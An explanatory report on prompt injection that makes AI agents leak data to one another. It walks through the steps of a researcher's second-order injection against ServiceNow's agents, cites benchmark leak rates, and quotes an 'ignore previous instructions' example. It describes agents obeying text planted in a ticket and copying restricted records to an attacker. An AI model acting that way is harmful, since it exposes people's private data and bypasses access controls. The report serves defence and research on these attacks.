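# Human checkpoints and data leaks between AI agents: what oversight stops, what it costs and what can replace it

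## What are AI agents, and what does a human checkpoint do?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools, with little or no step-by-step direction from a person. A tool is a function that the surrounding software lets the model use, for example to read a customer record, update a support ticket or send an email. Businesses use agents for work that spans several computer systems, and often connect agents so that one can hand part of a job to another.

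An outsider can exploit this arrangement by planting instructions in text that an agent will read. That agent, or another one further along the chain, may follow them and pass private data to someone with no right to it. After demonstrating such a leak on ServiceNow's business software, the security researcher Aaron Costello said that only a human in the loop would fix it. "Human in the loop" usually means a human checkpoint, where an agent must wait for a person to approve an action. What a checkpoint can catch depends a good deal on where in the agent's work it falls.

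### How an agent works

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only produces text. When that text includes a request for a tool, the program around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the task is done or another stopping condition is met. Earlier requests and results stay in the text and serve as the agent's short-term memory.

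*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to submit receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and files the claim. If the expense system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent, which does not have the cap, may pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. The agent chooses its next step based on what it has just read instead of following a script, so it can handle surprises, but a stranger's text can also steer it.

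A checkpoint belongs in the harness. If the harness holds every outgoing email until a person approves it, the model cannot send one on its own, whatever it has read. Telling the model in its instructions to ask first is much weaker, because the model may follow other text it reads instead.

For larger jobs, developers split the work among several agents. In the research system that Anthropic described in June 2025, a lead agent coordinates the work and delegates to specialised subagents that run in parallel. An orchestrator is an agent or component that divides a task and assigns the parts. A subagent gets its goal from another model and returns its answer as text for the orchestrator to read. An outsider's words can therefore enter through one agent and reach a second that never opened the original document. An inter-agent path is a route by which data or instructions pass from one agent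 to another and then out of the system. Anthropic acknowledges that subagents make it harder for users to follow and steer the work, because there is no longer a single thread of actions to look at.

### Why planted instructions work

Untrusted content is text that comes from someone other than the person the agent works for. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in that content so that the agent follows them. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A recruiter's system asks a model to score each CV against the job requirements. One candidate, who has no access to the system, hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection, and it is the form that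 matters most for agents because they spend much of their time reading other people's documents.

Databases once had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately, so the database can never treat the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the text so far, and the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV are part of the same sequence.

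Developers label the parts of that sequence as the user's words, the model's own reasoning or the output of tools. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how strongly these labels affect the model's internal activity. The researchers put identical passages of web text under different labels and trained simple classifiers on that activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifiers could only learn the effect of the label. The researchers then took text that users had written in 200 real conversations and labelled it as tool output. Across four models, the classifiers still gave this text an average probability of 76 to 88 percent of being user text. That probability should have been close to zero if the labels determined how the models represent text, so the style of the writing had more influence than the label.

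This affected how the agents behaved. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, the planted command worked 2 percent of the time where it registered least as the user's voice and 70 percent where it registered most. The four models have 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may separate the roles better. In another of the team's experiments, plain injected commands worked at most 2 percent of the time on all but one of the models. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to training on familiar attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports outside tests in which most injected commands failed even against models without extra safeguards. Training therefore lowers the odds that an attack succeeds, in some cases by a lot. But it does not supply the boundary that parameterised queries gave to databases, and David C thinks it quite possible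 that agents will never have one.

### What a leak needs

An agent that follows a planted instruction does not necessarily leak anything. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the three ingredients that together make theft easy:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away.

Security specialists call the last step exfiltration, which means moving data to a person or place not entitled to it. Even without email, stolen data can travel inside a web address if a tool can make a web request, load an image from an outside address or show the user a link to click.

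A single tool may provide all of this. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting service, that let an agent read public issues (which anyone can file), read private code repositories and create pull requests (proposed code changes). An attacker could write an instruction in a public issue that got the agent to put private material in a pull request. Email is nearly as convenient for an attacker, because anybody can write to the inbox that the agent reads. Vendors usually repair such flaws by blocking the route through which the data leaves, so the attacker no longer receives anything, although the model may be as easy to fool as before.

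Willison is scornful of products that claim to catch, say, 95 percent of injections, which he calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep rephrasing an instruction and needs only one version to get through. Willison advises users to avoid combining the three ingredients, and Meta's later "Agents Rule of Two" sets a similar limit for agents that run without supervision.

The risk of a data leak is harder to spot when agents are connected. One agent might read tickets from the public but have no access to personnel files, while another can open the files but not the tickets. Each looks safe when an administrator inspects it separately. But if the first can pass requests to the second, and either can send messages out, an attacker could use a public ticket to steal personnel files.

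### Whose authority the agent uses

In that chain, an agent with a valid right to open the personnel files does so on the attacker's behalf, so the attacker never has to break into them. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after an incident described in Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The incident happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

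Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics about its use in a file there, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

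Hardy could not blame any one piece of code. The compiler drew authority from both the user who ran it and its own licence, and it could not specify which of them a given request relied on. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but soon found that some programs needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. A user without rights to the billing file would have had no token to give the compiler, so the trick would have failed without any extra check.

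An agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It may act with the access rights of the employee who started it, of its own account, or of some mix of the two, even when text in a stranger's ticket prompts the action. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that designers should focus on limiting the damage. One rule he recommends, which came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. While reading email from the public, an agent would then have no more access than the public has.

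That rule is a strict version of a much older principle, least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", and compared the principle to the military's "need-to-know". Least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. But some jobs need all three of Willison's ingredients. An agent that answers customers' questions about their accounts has to read messages from outside, look up private records and send replies, so least privilege would still leave it with all three.

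The same paper gives another principle for cases like this, separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys, held by different people, is safer than a lock that needs one, because a single deception is not enough to open it. A human checkpoint applies this principle to an agent, so an attacker who fools the model still has to get past a person.

### How much the agent does alone

The developer chooses how often a person must approve an agent's actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the user's role.

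| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request and suggests actions | Plans the work, makes the decisions, approves any suggestion before it takes effect |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan, divides the tasks, takes over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, asks for advice | Gives feedback, pauses the agent, requests changes |
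| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets a blocker | Supplies passwords, resolves failures, signs off on consequential actions |
| 5. Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the activity log, uses an emergency off-switch |

A very capable model can run at a low level of autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every step. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends largely on the tools an agent has. A program that only runs calculations in the background all day has high autonomy and little agency. Someone trying to prevent leaks can reduce an agent's autonomy by adding a checkpoint, or reduce its agency by narrowing its permissions, which may let it keep working alone.

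Feng and colleagues use "user" to mean whoever issues the initial request, which in a system of several agents is often another agent. A subagent can therefore ask its user for approval, as required, and receive it from an orchestrator that has read the same planted text. This approval is not a human checkpoint, even if the settings label it as one.

### Four ways to oversee an agent

People supervise agents by approving each action, approving a plan, watching with the power to stop the agent, or reviewing the record afterwards. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated, from a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, that 73 percent had a human in the loop in some way. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification of the calls, and "in some way" is a broad category. To prevent a leak, a person must decide before the data leaves, and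 that decision must control the action that sends it.

Approval of each action can meet that test. In Anthropic's apps, a user can let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends anyone an invitation. If the user refuses, the invitation isn't sent. But the checkpoint has to cover the right action. Someone who approves opening a customer record doesn't learn where its contents will go. The person also has to notice that something is wrong, which is hard if the request shows a tool's name but leaves out the recipient or the data. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for approval of each action by default until August 2026, when the company began replacing this on most subscription plans with an automated check.

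Approving a plan takes less effort than approving each action. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent lists its intended steps, and the user can edit them before any work begins. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of requests to permit a single action. This suggests that they read plans more carefully, although they may well reject plans for reasons unrelated to security. But the user approves the plan before the agent reads any untrusted content, so the agent encounters planted instructions only after the decision. Approval then prevents a leak only if the software restricts the agent to the approved steps. Even that may not be enough, because if the plan includes an email to a client, the planted instructions can change the email's contents.

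Many experienced users of Claude Code watch the agent and interrupt it when necessary. Anthropic found that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent among people with about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of the agent's turns to around 9 percent. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, and it may be. But the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent) and because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17 percent), and none of the leading reasons concerned security. A watcher can prevent a leak if the agent first does something suspicious, such as opening records unrelated to its task, and can cut short a theft that takes many steps. But sending an email takes only one tool call, so a watcher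 may have no chance to stop it. Anthropic counts sending an email to a customer among the irreversible actions, which made up only 0.8 percent of the calls in its sample.

Review afterwards can only reveal a leak that has already happened, although it may help prevent the next one. David C recommends logging tool use and, where possible, all of the model's inputs and outputs, because attackers usually have to refine their attempts and the failed calls may appear in the log before one succeeds. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed the same approach in 1975 as "compromise recording". They compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get at the papers only by damaging the cabinet, and the owner will see the damage. They doubted that it would work as well for computers, since copying a file damages nothing and a clever intruder can alter the log.

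## How did ServiceNow's agents leak data, and why was a human called the only fix?

ServiceNow sells software that organisations use to run help desks, customer support and personnel services. Much of this work involves tickets, in which someone describes a problem for staff or software to read and act on. The company released its AI agents for this work under the brand Now Assist, which is called Otto in its newest documentation.

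In 2025 Aaron Costello led research at AppOmni, a company that looks for risky settings in cloud software, and found that a ticket could make ServiceNow's agents hand over private records. His own account, which AppOmni published that November, is the fullest. ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, so the two companies disagree only about what it means.

### The attack

Costello placed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One, here called the sorting agent, reads incident tickets and summarises them. The other, the records agent, can read, create and update tickets and similar records. Costello also created a user with very few rights, who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's. The aim was to get this user the contents of a restricted ticket, INC0000001, which the platform's access rules would not let the user open. The attack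 then went as follows:

1. The low-privileged user filed a new ticket, INC0000002, and wrote instructions for AI agents in its description field. The text presented an extra chore as a condition of the agent's real job. The agent first had to fetch the description of INC0000001 and copy it into this ticket, and could ask other agents for help if it lacked the means.
2. The administrator asked the sorting agent to handle INC0000002, as an administrator might on any working day.
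3. The sorting agent read the description and treated the chore as part of its task. It could not edit records, so the platform searched for an agent that could and found the records agent.
4. The records agent read the restricted ticket and wrote its contents into INC0000002.
5. The low-privileged user opened INC0000002, which was the user's own ticket, and read the stolen text.

The planted text also told the agent to carry on with the original job afterwards, so the administrator could still get the summary and have no reason to suspect anything.

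Costello calls this second-order prompt injection, a form of indirect prompt injection. The attacker stores text in a record, and an agent working for someone else later reads it. The attacker never prompts an agent, and in this case had no access to one. Costello considers any agent exposed if its job involves reading a field that someone other than its user filled in.

The attack exposed data within ServiceNow's platform, through an ordinary edit to a ticket the attacker was entitled to read, so stopping agents from sending email would not have prevented the leak. In other tests, Costello got agents to email the contents of records to an outside address, on a system set up to send mail, and to give an attacker's account the administrator role. The possible damage depended on which tools the agents within reach had.

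Costello reports that these attacks worked but gives no success rate. In December 2025, ServiceNow's *AI Agents FAQ & Troubleshooting* (2025) listed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the default model for coordinating agents. A later update moved customers who use OpenAI's models to GPT-5.4, which may well resist a text like Costello's more often. But the route the data took does not depend on the model, and one success was enough to show that the route existed.

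### Three defaults that connected the agents

Nobody had told the sorting agent that the records agent existed. ServiceNow's agents can find one another while they work, even if no one has put them in a shared workflow, through a feature called agent discovery. Two background components run it. The ReAct Engine passes information between agents and delegates tasks, and when it needs an agent for a task, the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable one. According to Costello, discovery depended on three conditions, and ServiceNow's default settings met all of them:

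- **The language model had to support discovery.** Customers could choose ServiceNow's own model or OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure service, and both supported it.
- **The agents had to belong to the same team.** When a customer deployed several agents to the same chat assistant, the platform put them in one team automatically.
- **Each agent had to be discoverable.** The platform marked an agent as discoverable when the customer published it.

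A customer who published a harmless agent that reads tickets and a powerful one that edits them could therefore create a path between them without choosing to. Costello writes that most users, and even administrators, do not know the components behind discovery exist.

It is also normal for these agents to ask each other for help. The sample instructions in ServiceNow's *Create an AI agent* (2025) include a tool for checking with other agents when the current one may be unable to finish a task. The planted text's suggestion to look for another agent therefore matched behaviour that ServiceNow encourages.

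### Why the access rules and the filter did not stop it

ServiceNow's access control lists specify the roles a person needs in order to do something. They stopped the low-privileged user from opening INC0000001, but they did not stop the agents, because the agents were using the administrator's rights.

According to ServiceNow's guide *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, an agent runs by default as the person who started it. When it calls another agent, the platform checks the identity passed down by the caller against the second agent's access list. In Costello's test, that identity was always an administrator's, and every check passed. The guide also warns that an access list controls only who can start an agent, not what the agent can reach once it is running.

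None of these rules depended on who had written the text that prompted the action. This is the confused deputy problem that Hardy described at Tymshare, with a ticket playing the role of the file name. ServiceNow also logs what such an agent does under the name of the logged-in user, which makes the logs misleading, because an investigator would see an administrator copying one ticket into another.

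ServiceNow also has a filter, Now Assist Guardian, that looks for prompt injection in the text going to a model. Costello had it switched on throughout the tests, but does not say whether it was set to block attempts or only log them. As of July 2025, ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* described a filter that detected and logged attempts, with blocking as an extra option. If the filter was only logging, it may have recognised the planted text and let it through as configured.

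Blocking might not have helped much either. *ServiceNow Now Assist Guardian*, a post by the employee MdKamranA on the company's community site, describes how ServiceNow's own version of the filter works (customers can also choose Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's). A fast classifier scores each text. If the score suggests an attack, a larger language model checks the result and can overturn it. This reduces false alarms, but an attack that the classifier misses never reaches the larger model.

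ServiceNow trained the classifier on known techniques such as role-playing, encoded text and orders to ignore earlier instructions. The ticket in Costello's main example set out a procedure, as many help-desk tickets do, and didn't tell the agent to ignore anything. A filter couldn't have recognised the theft from the text alone, because only the access lists showed that the ticket's author had no right to read INC0000001.

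MdKamranA describes a planned version of Guardian that would check more than the text of a request. If a request claimed that a manager had approved a $10,000 reimbursement, for example, the software would look for the approval in the workflow system and refuse the request if there was none.

### ServiceNow's reply, and the defaults since

Costello demonstrated the attack to ServiceNow's security team and sent it a draft of the post. In AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, published in early 2026, Costello recounted that the team said the system was operating "as designed". ServiceNow left the feature switched on, but it rewrote its documentation to make the risk clearer and emailed customers about it, crediting Costello and AppOmni.

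Costello partly agreed with that description. He told The Hacker News in November 2025 that the leak was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain default options. ServiceNow did patch another flaw that AppOmni found, in October 2025, according to CyberScoop. That flaw, which AppOmni named BodySnatcher, let an attacker impersonate a user by knowing only the user's email address. Unlike impersonation, agents sharing out work is something many customers want, and ServiceNow sells its agents on that basis. But by calling the behaviour intended, the company left each customer to find and change the settings for itself.

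There is no public record of criminals using the technique. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of commercial agents hosted at MIT, classes AppOmni's work as risk research rather than an incident. It also found no outside testing of ServiceNow's agents, so Costello's experiments are the main independent evidence about them.

ServiceNow's documentation up to September 2026 suggests that the defaults behind the leak are largely unchanged. Its current reference page lists Azure OpenAI as the default model provider, one of the two that Costello listed as supporting discovery. The same page shows that Virtual Agent, the company's chat assistant, can still discover agents unless an administrator sets the relevant property to "never". Administrators can still turn off discovery for individual agents.

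ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents release notes* for its Zurich release list many changes, but none to the automatic teams. They include a new "Route" mode for when an agent needs help from another in the middle of a task, so ServiceNow has kept developing this kind of collaboration. Since a 2025 update, the company has also switched on certain agents automatically for new customers, according to its *Now Assist skills, agents, and agentic workflows on by default*.

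ServiceNow has tightened some protections. Role masking now lets administrators limit which of a user's roles an agent can use. New installations also deny access to an agent unless a rule allows it, whereas earlier ones allowed access by default. The new default would not have stopped Costello's attack, which relied on an administrator who was allowed to start the agents.

The filter has changed too. By March 2026, the same ServiceNow page on prompt injection listed "block and log" as the default action, except for custom and core platform skills. Another page, ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian*, still describes blocking as something the customer has to configure, so customers would be wise to check their settings.

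The most relevant change may be to the records agent. ServiceNow's *Record management AI agent*, updated in August 2026, describes an agent that fetches a record, shows it to the user, and updates or creates records only "if the user approves". If the harness enforces this, a person must now approve the step that leaked INC0000001. But ServiceNow lists the agent's tools without stating whether each one waits for approval, so the requirement could be only an instruction to the model.

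### Supervised mode, and the setting that overrides it

ServiceNow offers a checkpoint outside the model. Customers choose an execution mode for each tool, either supervised or autonomous. ServiceNow's *Add a record operation to an AI agent* explains that a supervised tool, unlike an autonomous one, needs input from a staff member while it runs. In the newest release, ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* (September 2026) still presents supervision as optional for sensitive or critical actions.

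Costello found that the attacks succeeded only when tools could run autonomously, and recommends supervised mode for any tool that changes records or sends email. In the demonstration, the tool that wrote to INC0000002 most needed supervision. Even with supervision, the administrator would have seen a request to update the ticket they had just asked the agent to work on. That would look routine unless the screen also showed the new text and its source.

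A single system property, sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override, can remove these checkpoints. It is off by default. Costello explains that when an administrator turns it on, any agent with at least one autonomous tool runs all of its tools autonomously, including those marked as supervised. If someone had set every dangerous tool to wait for approval, a colleague who wanted a workflow to run faster could undo that without changing the tools' own settings.

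For agents built in code, a tool's default mode is "copilot", according to ServiceNow's programming reference *AiAgent*. This seems to correspond to the safer, supervised setting, and the alternative is "autopilot". But the reference's full example sets all three of its tools to autopilot, including one that saves new entries to a database, so a developer who copied it would get an agent with no checkpoints.

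ServiceNow customers can set an agent to start whenever a new record appears, and ServiceNow notes that such agents run without a user in the conversation. A stranger's ticket could then be enough to start the agent, and any supervised tool it tried to use would have to wait until someone came to review it.

ServiceNow describes a looser human role than Costello does. Its FAQ describes "human on the loop" systems, in which people mainly monitor the agents and step in when necessary, though it also says staff can review a plan before the agent carries it out. Monitoring would have been a weak defence here, because the theft took only one read and one write.

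### The case for a human, in four premises

Costello told AdExchanger that only a human in the loop would fix the problem, but conceded that requiring one would take away some of the automation customers pay for. He thought ServiceNow should at least keep communication between agents off by default.

He did not set out a formal argument, but the claim seems to rest on four premises:

1. Agents must read untrusted content to do their jobs.
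2. Language models cannot reliably separate data from instructions.
3. A recruited agent acts with the authority of the person who started the first one.
4. No automatic check can tell the bad request from a good one.

If all four are true, some planted instructions will get through with enough authority to do harm, and no software will catch them. That leaves a person. (The argument also assumes that the person would notice the bad request, which needs evidence of its own.)

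The first premise is hard to dispute in a help desk, because an agent cannot sort tickets without reading what people write in them. The second premise requires only that prompt injection attacks sometimes succeed, and it has good support in the experiments of Ye and colleagues. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, describes defence against these attacks as continuing work.

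The third premise accurately describes ServiceNow's default, but customers can change it. An agent can run under a fixed account with its own roles. When an event starts the agent, the administrator can choose whose identity it takes on, and one option is the caller, the person who reported the problem. In Costello's test the caller was the attacker, who couldn't open INC0000001, so an agent running as the caller couldn't have opened it either. Running the agent as the caller is close to the rule on dropping privileges that David C recommends.

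Even if the first three premises hold everywhere, they show only that a leak is possible. Software might still refuse the final step, so they don't show that a person is needed to stop the leak. The claim that a human is the only fix therefore depends on the premise that no automatic check can tell a bad request from a good one.

That premise is plausible for checks that look only at the wording. Help-desk staff copy text from one ticket to another for good reasons, and a request to do so reads much the same whoever wrote it. But software can also check permissions. ServiceNow's access lists already showed that the owner of INC0000002 was not allowed to read INC0000001. A rule that compared the permitted readers of the two tickets could have blocked the copy, regardless of whether the request sounded suspicious.

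Costello's post also recommends two measures that don't require a person's approval. One is to divide the agents into separate teams, each with only the agents needed for a particular task. The sorting agent then could not have reached the records agent, whatever instructions the ticket contained. Costello writes that this "greatly reduces" the potential impact but does not remove all risk, since a hijacked agent can still misuse its own team's capabilities.

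The other is continuous monitoring. Costello suggests comparing the task the user set with the tools the agents then used, and writes that a harmful deviation "can usually be determined relatively quickly" this way. In the demonstration, a request to categorise a ticket led to an edit containing another ticket's text, a mismatch that this comparison should catch. If software can make the comparison, an automatic check can often tell the bad request from a good one.

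AppOmni sells software that does this. Costello's post promotes the product, AgentGuard, as a way to detect suspicious behaviour and alert customers in real time. AppOmni went further in its launch announcement, issued through Business Wire on 19 November 2025, saying that AgentGuard "prevents prompt-injection attacks" and quarantines malicious users. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and AppOmni had a commercial reason to publicise both the danger and the remedy. The remark about a human in the loop is harder to attribute to salesmanship, because a company that sells automated monitoring gains little from the idea that only a person can solve the problem. AppOmni's site now lists Costello as its former chief of security research.

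He may have meant, more narrowly, that a human was the only fix as long as customers kept agent discovery working as ServiceNow designed it. On that reading, separate teams would not count as a fix, because they give up some of the collaboration. Monitoring and a rule about who may read what would still count.

"Fix" may instead have meant ending the risk completely. Separate teams don't do that, but Costello's post doesn't promise that human approval does either. It describes supervised mode as "drastically reducing the risk of a successful attack".

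## How often do agents leak data through one another?

Costello's experiments on ServiceNow's platform showed that an attack can make data leak between agents, but not how often it works. Research published in 2026 gives some rates. In one set of tests, an attack that crossed three agents succeeded about once in seven queries against the weakest model and never in 3,000 runs against the strongest. Agents also pass one another private data they don't need when nobody is attacking them, and this happens much more often than leaks caused by attacks. Most of the models in this research are now old, and newer ones resist planted instructions much better.

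### One planted entry, three agents

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a small version of a common business system. An orchestrator takes questions from employees and passes work to two other agents. One turns a question into a database query and reports the answer, and the other writes and sends emails. The database has a public table of employees and their departments, and a private table with their social security numbers. The database agent can open the private table only when the person asking has the right to see it. Otherwise, the agent cannot tell that the table exists.

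An attacker without that right gains nothing by asking for the numbers. Instead, the attacker plants text in the public table, in the field for a department's name, and waits for someone with more access to ask an ordinary question. The attack then takes four steps:

1. The database agent reads the planted text while looking up the answer.
2. It fetches the social security numbers, which the employee's rights allow.
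3. It returns them to the orchestrator with an instruction to send them to a certain address.
4. The orchestrator passes this on to the email agent, which sends the numbers to the attacker.

Naik and colleagues wrote ten planted texts. Some claimed that the request could not proceed until the numbers had been sent to the attacker's address, some cited an audit policy, some imposed a fixed format on the answer, and one combined all three tactics. Each text had two versions, one for an attacker who knows how the database is laid out and one for an attacker who does not. The researchers ran each version ten times with every combination of five harmless questions and three database sizes, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. They counted a leak only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address.

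The paper reports the expected number of queries per leak (runs divided by leaks), so a figure of 7 means about one query in seven leaked the data. The ranges below cover the three database sizes. The last two columns come from a variant with no email agent, in which the planted text told the agents to copy the private numbers into the public table, where the attacker could read them.

| Model | Email, layout unknown | Email, layout known | Public table, layout unknown | Public table, layout known |
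|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7–13 | 4–6 | 8–13 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14–20 | 9–17 | 24–62 | 3–4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34–56 | 17–23 | 42–63 | 8–10 |
| o4-mini | no leaks | 1 leak in 1,500 runs | 225–500 | 16–100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no leaks | no leaks | 78–500 | 9–12 |

(The paper gives one of the GPT-4.1-mini figures as 9 in one place and 13 in others. The table uses 13.)

These are averages over texts of very different quality. When the layout was unknown, the text that combined all three tactics got data out of GPT-4.1 once every 10 to 17 queries, while the texts that only imposed a format almost never worked. A competent attacker would presumably use the best text available, so the averages probably understate the danger from such an attacker.

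Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked data by email, and its database agent often told the user that the planted entry looked malicious. But almost identical texts worked when they asked for the data to be copied into the public table. In one of those runs, the agent treated the text as a genuine "blocking message" and looked for a way round it. The researchers suspect that Anthropic had trained the model to recognise phishing, and that it recognised the attack by the suspicious email address. If so, the model had learned to resist phishing rather than planted instructions in general.

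The public-table variant also more closely resembles the ServiceNow leak, in which the stolen text ended up in a ticket. In that variant, GPT-4.1, ServiceNow's default model in late 2025, leaked once every 42 to 63 queries when the attacker did not know the layout. This is perhaps the closest figure to a success rate for Costello's attack, though the platform and the planted texts differed.

### What the extra agent adds

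Some of this risk would exist with a single agent, but an orchestrator can make a leak several times more likely. Naik and colleagues tested this by removing the orchestrator, so that the user spoke directly to the database agent, and again planting text with instructions to copy the data into the public table. With the layout unknown, GPT-4.1 leaked once every 167 to 250 queries, about a quarter as often as with the orchestrator. GPT-4.1-mini also leaked less, and Claude Sonnet 4 stopped leaking. But o4-mini's leak rate changed little, and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked slightly more often.

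The researchers don't explain the difference. One possibility is that the planted text can still work through the orchestrator when the database agent doesn't act on it at first. If the database agent reports that it must copy some numbers before it can answer, the orchestrator may tell it to go ahead. The database agent then receives the attacker's request as an instruction from its own user.

For this attack, the model that reads the untrusted content matters more than the model that orchestrates. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini powered the agents below it, the system leaked once every 6 to 16 queries, not much better than GPT-4.1-mini alone. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the wording that Claude might have recognised never reached it. With the two models swapped, four of the six conditions produced no leaks,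 and the worst produced one in 84 queries. This is a problem for companies that save money by giving routine reading to a small model and keeping the expensive one for coordination.

### From one query to a week of queries

Even a rate of one leak in 500 queries can be too high, because the planted text stays in the database and each new query can trigger a leak. Naik and colleagues give the example of a company with 100 people who each make one query a day. The company makes 500 queries in a five-day working week, so it can expect one leak a week.

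If each query has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a leak, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak after *n* queries is 1 − (1 − 1/500)ⁿ. At 100 queries a day, that chance is 18 percent after the first day, 63 percent after five days, when the expected number of leaks reaches one, and 95 percent after fifteen. The attacker needs only one leak, because it exposes the whole list of social security numbers, up to 100 in the largest test database.

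The calculation also assumes that every question leads the database agent to the planted text and that everyone who asks is allowed to open the private table. All five test questions involved the field with the planted text, but in a real company many would not, and few employees can see social security numbers. If only one query in ten met both conditions, the expected wait for a leak would be 50 days. At GPT-4.1-mini's leak rate of about one in seven, the same company could still expect a leak on the first day.

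Claude Sonnet 4 leaked nothing in 3,000 runs of the email tests, but that doesn't rule out a leak on this timescale either. The result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about one leak in 1,000 runs, even for these ten texts. At 100 exposed queries a day, that rate would mean a leak about every ten days.

The company might notice before then, because the planted text disrupts ordinary work even when no data is stolen. Without an attack, GPT-4.1 answered 92 to 100 percent of the harmless questions correctly. That fell to 65 to 78 percent when the database contained planted text and the attacker didn't know the layout. Someone who asks which department a colleague works in and gets a strange reply about an audit may well report it.

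### Private data that agents share without an attack

An agent can also give another agent more data than that agent needs because the data is available. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to a second agent that was checking details, then returned an appointment confirmation to the user that leaked nothing.

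To measure how often this happens, the researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios, split equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contains 29 private fields, such as diagnoses or account numbers, but the task needs only three. Two specialists in the subject judged which fields were needed. The researchers ran each scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, which gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

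In the two-agent version, at least one unneeded private field appeared in the messages between agents in 68.8 percent of runs, and in the final output in 27.2 percent. The single agent put private data in its final output more often, in 43.2 percent of runs. Splitting the work therefore seemed to reduce leaks in the final output, although the researchers note that the coordinator's more structured instructions may explain some of the difference. In 41.7 percent of runs, the agents shared unneeded private data with each other but the final output contained none, so a person who approved only final outputs would have had no reason to object.

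This definition of a leak is much broader than the one in *OMNI-LEAK*. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish between breaking a rule that agents should share only what a task needs, raising the risk of a later theft, and an actual breach, in which data reaches someone with no right to it. Their benchmark measures only the first, so the 68.8 percent figure is not the chance of a theft. A run counts as a leak if one unneeded phone number passes between two agents belonging to the same company, even if nobody outside the company sees it. Such sharing may still break data protection law, and it gives an attacker who takes over one agent more to steal.

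Most of these leaks were paraphrases, such as a remark that a patient was being treated for diabetes, so the researchers relied largely on a language model to find them. A human expert checked 100 of the detected leaks and agreed that 94 were leaks.

Leak rates also varied widely by model. Mistral Large put unneeded private data in its inter-agent messages in 96.2 percent of runs, GPT-4o in 76.8 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 28.1 percent. All five models tested date from 2024, and because models of the same age differed this much, the average is a poor guide to what a current model would do.

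Half of the scenarios included an attack, but the attacks made almost no difference to the leak rate. For messages between agents, the rate was 69.3 percent without an attack, 70.6 percent with a weak attacker and 66.3 percent with a strong one. The paper elsewhere suggests that attacks roughly double the rate, but it compares the main results with a separate, smaller test, and the figures above contradict it. The paper's "attack success rate" of about 80 percent also overstates their effect, because it counts any private field that leaks in an attacked run, including those that the agents would have shared anyway.

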